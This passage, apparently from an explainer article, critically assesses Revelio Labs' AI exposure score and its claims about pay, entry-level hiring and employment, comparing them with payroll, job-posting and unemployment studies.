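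These studies tested the Eloundou rubric, not Revelio's prompt, but the same reasoning applies to the 2024 Revelio score because it relied on one model and one prompt. A yes-or-no question might produce more agreement than a rubric with several labels, but Simon's question gave no threshold for time or quality, which leaves more room for interpretation. Revelio could cheaply measure the agreement between models by giving several of them the same 500 activities and publishing how often their answers differ.

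### Do the ratings rest on evidence?

When a model rates its ability to do a task such as reconciling accounts, it does so without performing the task. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, a column from the Washington research organization Equitable Growth, says that exposure scores "are not measurements; they are conjecture". That seems too harsh for tasks like summarizing a document, where models have been used and tested extensively, but it is fair for ratings of tasks that few people have tried to hand over.

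Mouchel and colleagues propose giving the rating models news articles and research abstracts about what AI can currently do, plus O*NET data on working conditions. When the ratings with and without this material differed, judges preferred the rating made with it in over 72% of cases. With the material included, changing the models' temperature setting altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels.

Their next study, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), gave less support to the idea. It used seven models to rate 18,796 tasks and compared the results with actual use of Claude. When a task that people had used Claude for was paired with one that they hadn't, the Eloundou score ranked the first higher about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. The seven models' combined ratings did so 81% of the time without the added evidence and 80% with it, so the evidence did not improve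 the ranking of tasks. It did bring occupation scores somewhat closer to observed use, and it lowered average exposure from 0.47 to 0.31.

Claude usage is also an imperfect test. A lawyer may use a specialized legal service instead, and people don't use AI for some suitable tasks because nobody has set up the software. But it does check a score against actual behavior, and Revelio could run such a check on its own score.

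### Why can rankings agree when levels differ?

Defenders of exposure scores can reply that the order of occupations matters more than the exact percentages, and there is good evidence that the order is fairly stable. Task scores from two versions of the GPT-4 prompt in the Eloundou study had a correlation of about 0.7. Mouchel and colleagues used different models, a new rubric and a new weighting of tasks, and calibrated the result to Claude usage. Their occupation scores still had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from the Eloundou study, where 1 would mean an identical order.

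Two models can rank occupations in the same order but give them different scores. If one model scores three occupations at 20%, 40% and 60%, and a stricter model scores them at 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect, but only the first model puts an occupation above 50%. Something similar happened in the Mouchel study. The order stayed similar, but average occupational exposure fell from 0.35 to 0.25, and the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 36.2 million to 30.1 million.

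Even that comparison depends on how much credit tasks get when they are exposed only through software. With no credit, more workers are highly exposed under the new index than under the Eloundou score (8.6 million against 5.5 million), but with full credit, far fewer are (45.0 million against 74.1 million). The agreement between the two rankings also weakens when software gets no credit, with the rank correlation dropping to 0.54.

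Scores for particular occupations can also change a lot even when the overall correlation is high. The score for general pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05 and the one for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Such changes may not be noticeable when comparing large groups of occupations, but they would be to someone looking up a single occupation.

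Revelio's tracker is probably more reliable when it compares the most and least exposed fifths than a statement like "auditors have a score of 60%", because the level of the scores is what varies most between models and rubrics.

### Problems that better ratings would not solve

Sudhanshu Rai argued in a 2026 paper that the Felten and Eloundou scores largely measure how much cognitive work an occupation involves, rather than anything specific to AI. If so, a score could appear to predict AI's effects when the cause was something else that affected the same occupations, such as a downturn in office hiring.

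The Eloundou results partly support this. Earlier measures of automation and routine work, together with wages, explain between 60% and 72% of the variation in the scores. But exposure is lower in occupations where critical thinking and science are more important, and higher where writing and programming are, so the scores distinguish between kinds of cognitive work. Revelio's score could have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree, because its prompt ruled out some manual work and patient care in advance.

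Exposure scores also go out of date. BLS says its theoretical sources reflect AI from no later than mid-2023. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) trace how the Eloundou scores spread into policy work, often without the limitations stated in the original study. Zanele Munyikwa, who wrote Revelio's study of duties disappearing from job postings, is a co-author. Revelio's job-posting text is more current than a fixed list of tasks, but its scores will still be out of date if the ratings describe GPT-4o as it was in 2024.

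The obvious solution is to rate the work again with newer models, as Dominski and Lee (2025) did for a score that changes over time, but then the rater changes along with the AI capabilities it rates. If an occupation's score rises from 40% to 60% after a switch of models, AI may have improved, or the new model may give higher scores for the same capabilities. Having the new model also rate what AI could do in 2024 would help separate these explanations, though its information about the older systems' limits may be inaccurate.

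Finally, better ratings would not resolve Garicano's point that the tasks in a job can depend on one another. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks must be finished before others can begin, and that their analysis would be "largely invalidated" if occupations can't be meaningfully divided into tasks. If the internal reviewer can't check transactions until the staff have explained their procedures in interviews, the review might take almost as long as before, even if AI could do the checking in seconds.

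## What has Revelio Labs concluded from the score, and does the evidence support it?

Revelio Labs has used its exposure score to draw conclusions about pay, entry-level hiring and employment. Most of the patterns it reports seem real, but its data can't show how much of them AI caused, and the company is less careful about this in some articles than in others.

### Do exposed jobs pay more?

Revelio Labs published the first results in *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job* (2024), the article that announced the score. An exposure score ten percentage points higher was associated with a 25% higher salary. If that relationship compounds, an occupation with a score of 60% would pay about 56% more than one with a score of 40%.

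This correlation between pay and exposure mostly describes which jobs are exposed. Database administrators earned more than kitchen staff long before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused the difference. Simon was contrasting AI with earlier waves of automation, which mainly affected low-paid manual and routine jobs, and didn't claim that AI had caused the pay gap. The prompt's exclusion of some manual work may also have strengthened the correlation, though its exclusion of people management, which often pays well, would have weakened it.

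### Do workers earn more by adopting AI?

The same article makes a stronger claim about AI adoption, which it says "leads to" higher pay. Among workers in the same jobs, those who used AI tools earned 8% more.

Revelio identified adopters by keywords, many of which aren't specific to generative AI. Besides the dashboard programs Tableau and Power BI, the list in Simon's slides includes software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which engineers use to build machine-learning models. It also includes "ml", which a lab technician might write for milliliters. It's unclear from the slides whether Revelio used exactly this list for the salary estimate.

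Some of the 8% could therefore be a premium that employers already paid for technical skills before ChatGPT. An analyst who builds Tableau dashboards may earn more than one who works only in spreadsheets, even if neither has used a chatbot.

The salaries may be a problem too. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) explains that Revelio estimates pay with a machine-learning model, using information such as job title, seniority, employer, location and years at the company. If the 2024 article used these estimates, the model would estimate about the same salary for two coworkers who matched on all of these, even if only one used AI. The premium would then mostly reflect adopters working for better-paying companies, living in more expensive cities or holding more senior positions.

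Even with perfect data, people who take up new tools early may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings. It also found that users and non-users already had different wages before ChatGPT. A better test of the 8% would track the same workers' actual pay before and after they started using AI, and compare it with the pay of similar workers who started later.

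Simon also predicted that jobs with high exposure but low adoption, such as legal and customer support roles, were the most likely to be displaced. Simon sorted jobs by whether they were above or below the median on each measure, but didn't check whether the high-exposure, low-adoption jobs had lost workers.

### Did AI reduce entry-level hiring?

Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (August 2025) found that openings for entry-level jobs that typically require some college had fallen by more than 35% since January 2023. Its main result came from a regression, in which a ten-point higher exposure score was associated with 11% lower demand for entry-level roles and 7% higher demand for other roles.

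This suggests that AI is hurting juniors and helping their seniors, but the raw declines in job openings give a different picture:

| | High exposure | Low exposure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level roles | over 40% | 33% | a little over 7 points |
| Other roles | 27% | 16% | 11 points |

Entry-level openings fell more than others, and openings in exposed jobs fell more than those in less exposed jobs. But exposure made no more difference for entry-level roles than for other roles, and if anything made less. Senior openings in exposed jobs also fell by more than a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a 7% increase in demand.

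Revelio acknowledged that the positive result for senior roles "may seem at odds" with these declines. It attributed the difference to the regression's controls for a time trend, industry and month, which it said let it ask what would have happened without an economy-wide hiring slowdown.

That explanation seems incomplete, because a slowdown that reduced all openings by the same percentage would leave the relative gap between exposed and less exposed jobs unchanged. The industry controls could matter more, because technology companies employ many people in exposed jobs and cut entry-level hiring sharply.

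A bigger issue is that the regression, as Revelio describes it, compares how many openings different occupations have, while the raw figures compare how much openings have changed. In Revelio's example, demand for entry-level financial controllers, with exposure of about 40%, is 11% lower than demand for entry-level project administrators, at about 30%. If employers had always advertised 890 entry-level jobs for controllers and 1,000 for administrators, the regression could produce the same 11% difference even if AI had changed nothing. Companies may prefer experienced people for many exposed jobs.

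The 2025 article provides good evidence that entry-level hiring was weak, and some evidence that it was weakest in exposed jobs. But the contrast between juniors and seniors depends on the regression, and the article doesn't show that this contrast appeared only after ChatGPT's release.

### How does the 2026 tracker compare occupations?

The AI Labor Market Tracker handles this better because it measures changes within occupations. Revelio Labs compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and sets the gap in October 2022 to zero. The usual form of such a model is:

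**log(postings) = occupation effect + month effect + monthly gap × most exposed**

"Most exposed" is 1 for occupations in the top fifth and 0 for those in the bottom fifth. The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, such as controllers having fewer openings than administrators. The month effect removes changes that affect all occupations equally.

For example, suppose openings fall from 1,000 to 900 in the least exposed occupations and from 2,000 to 1,080 in the most exposed. The first group keeps 90% of its openings and the second keeps 54%. Since 54 is 40% less than 90, the gap is −40%.

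The method can't separate the effect of AI from other factors that affect exposed occupations more than others. If higher interest rates hurt software companies more than restaurants, the difference would show up in the gap.

In its first results, in July 2026, Revelio Labs found that employment had grown about 4% less since ChatGPT's launch in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. This doesn't necessarily mean that exposed occupations lost jobs. The gap was larger for younger workers.

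The gap in job postings is much larger but less stable. It was −29% in the September edition, still the latest in early November, compared with −40% in July. That would mean openings in the most exposed occupations recovered by about 18% in two months relative to those in the least exposed. Revelio Labs doesn't explain the change on the edition's main page. The July page itself shows −8.6 percentage points, labeled as a year-over-year figure. This is probably how much the gap changed in a year, which would be consistent with a gap of −40%.

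Some other July figures differ between pages. In August, Revelio Labs reported that 94% of the recent change in work activities occurred within occupations, while the September edition gives 89% for July. Mentions of recruiters "ghosting" candidates were up by about 9% since October 2022 in one account and by 3% in the other. These could be revisions or results for different periods. Revelio has also removed a chart from the July page's section on work activities and refers readers to an appendix note for the reason.

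A 40% gap in postings and a 4% gap in employment can both be right. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, and each year 20 leave and employers hire 20 replacements. If hiring fell by 40%, to 12, employment would fall by 8% in a year. If workers also held on to their jobs and only 13 left, employment would fall by 1%. Postings can also change more than hiring does, since Revelio finds that employers now post more than five jobs for each person they hire.

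### Do companies that adopt AI grow faster?

Revelio's results for adopters look more positive. Since October 2022, headcount at adopting firms has grown 27% more than at other firms. The difference is 31% for senior roles and 6% for junior ones.

The tracker counts a company as an adopter if it advertises for "AI integrators", people who build AI into a company's operations, so only companies that are hiring can qualify. A shrinking company that buys everyone a chatbot subscription and then freezes hiring would be counted as a non-adopter. Revelio says the adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so AI can't have caused all of the 27%.

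Spending records measure adoption more directly. *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* (Kharazian, 2026) describes a study in which economists at Revelio and Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, linked AI spending at more than 21,000 US firms to Revelio's workforce data. Adopters grew their headcount by 10.2% over two years, with all of the gains at the firms that spent heavily. Firms that spent little saw no statistically significant change.

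Revelio calls the results of the two methods "broadly similar". They agree on overall growth but not on junior workers. In the Ramp study, entry-level headcount at heavy spenders grew by 12%, a little faster than total headcount, while in the tracker, junior roles grew much more slowly than senior ones. The finding that adopting firms favor senior staff seems to depend on how the researchers measure adoption.

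The Ramp study has the same weakness as the tracker, since its adopters were also already larger and growing faster. Successful companies may have more money to spend on both AI and staff. Still, both studies are evidence against the idea that companies generally shrink once they adopt AI.

### Are employers cutting jobs in anticipation of AI?

Zweig and his colleagues distinguish exposure from displacement. According to the company's write-up of Zweig's CNBC interview, the share of job postings with high exposure has fallen by about five percentage points since November 2022, which is consistent with employers automating some of the work but "does not prove" that AI has replaced it. Another explanation, given in the tracker, is that employers may hire less because of what they expect AI to do, before they have fully deployed it.

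This would explain how hiring could fall in exposed occupations while adopters keep growing. It also makes some business sense. If a company isn't sure whether it will need junior analysts in two years, leaving a position empty is easier than hiring someone and laying them off later.

But the tracker sometimes presents employers' anticipation of AI as a finding. It describes reduced hiring in exposed occupations as an anticipatory effect and one of the most "visible and established" effects of AI. Its data show only that postings fell more in some occupations than in others, not whether employers cut them in anticipation of AI.

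Researchers could test the idea by asking employers what they expect from AI, then checking whether those with higher expectations cut hiring more than similar companies in the same industry. An experiment would provide stronger evidence, because giving new information to randomly chosen employers separates their beliefs about AI from their finances. Frank and colleagues cite one such experiment, in which employers who saw evidence of AI's capabilities came to believe it could automate more white-collar work but didn't change their hiring plans to match. They expected higher productivity and new roles instead.

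That result counts against anticipation, but it isn't decisive, because managers' budget decisions may differ from the plans they state in a survey.

Timing can also help identify the cause. Employers could hardly have cut jobs in early 2022 because of ChatGPT, which came out that November. If anticipation of AI started with ChatGPT, the gap should open after its release, including at companies that hadn't yet adopted AI. If interest rates were the cause, the gap should open when rates rise, and occupations equally sensitive to rates should do equally badly regardless of their AI exposure.

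### What do outside studies find?

The best support for Revelio's employment results comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026, using data from the payroll company ADP. Revelio's tracker copies the paper's basic design but uses different data and exposure scores, so the agreement between them gives Revelio's results some support.

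They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

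The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring. Workers in exposed jobs didn't become more likely to leave or lose them. The gap was also largest where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were replacing some junior work.

The weakest point is education. Without controls, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the control removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which is right, and they don't claim that AI caused the gap.

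*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, is more skeptical. It used postings from another data company, Lightcast, and an exposure measure based partly on actual AI use. Postings for exposed occupations declined relative to others, but the gap began to open before 2022 and stopped growing after 2023. If AI had gradually displaced this work, the gap should have appeared after ChatGPT's release and kept growing.

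The New York Fed researchers also found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. This conflicts with the tracker, which shows a decline mostly in junior roles. The two analyses use different exposure measures and different definitions of "junior", and either difference could explain the conflict. Until someone runs both definitions on the same postings, Revelio's claim about junior postings is less certain than the payroll evidence on young workers' employment.

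Frank and colleagues, including Simon, raise a similar problem using Revelio's own profiles. They followed 10.6 million people and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gaps opened before ChatGPT's release. In unemployment records, the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations also started rising before the release, in early 2022, and leveled off afterward.

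They also found that this risk tracked interest rates. A model without interest rates showed a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but it was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to rates. Iscenko and Millet came to a similar conclusion about job postings, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*.

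Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably reply that controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes their estimate for young workers, and that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. They acknowledge that trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed somewhat before ChatGPT. But by November 2022, exposed occupations were back to about their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline was more than a return to normal.

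The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so Frank's unemployment measure would miss most of a decline caused by reduced hiring. Frank's profile data do include graduates, but they cover job starts only through December 2024, before the payroll gap widened to 19%. Hiring could have weakened in 2022 for other reasons and then stayed weak for young workers partly because of AI.
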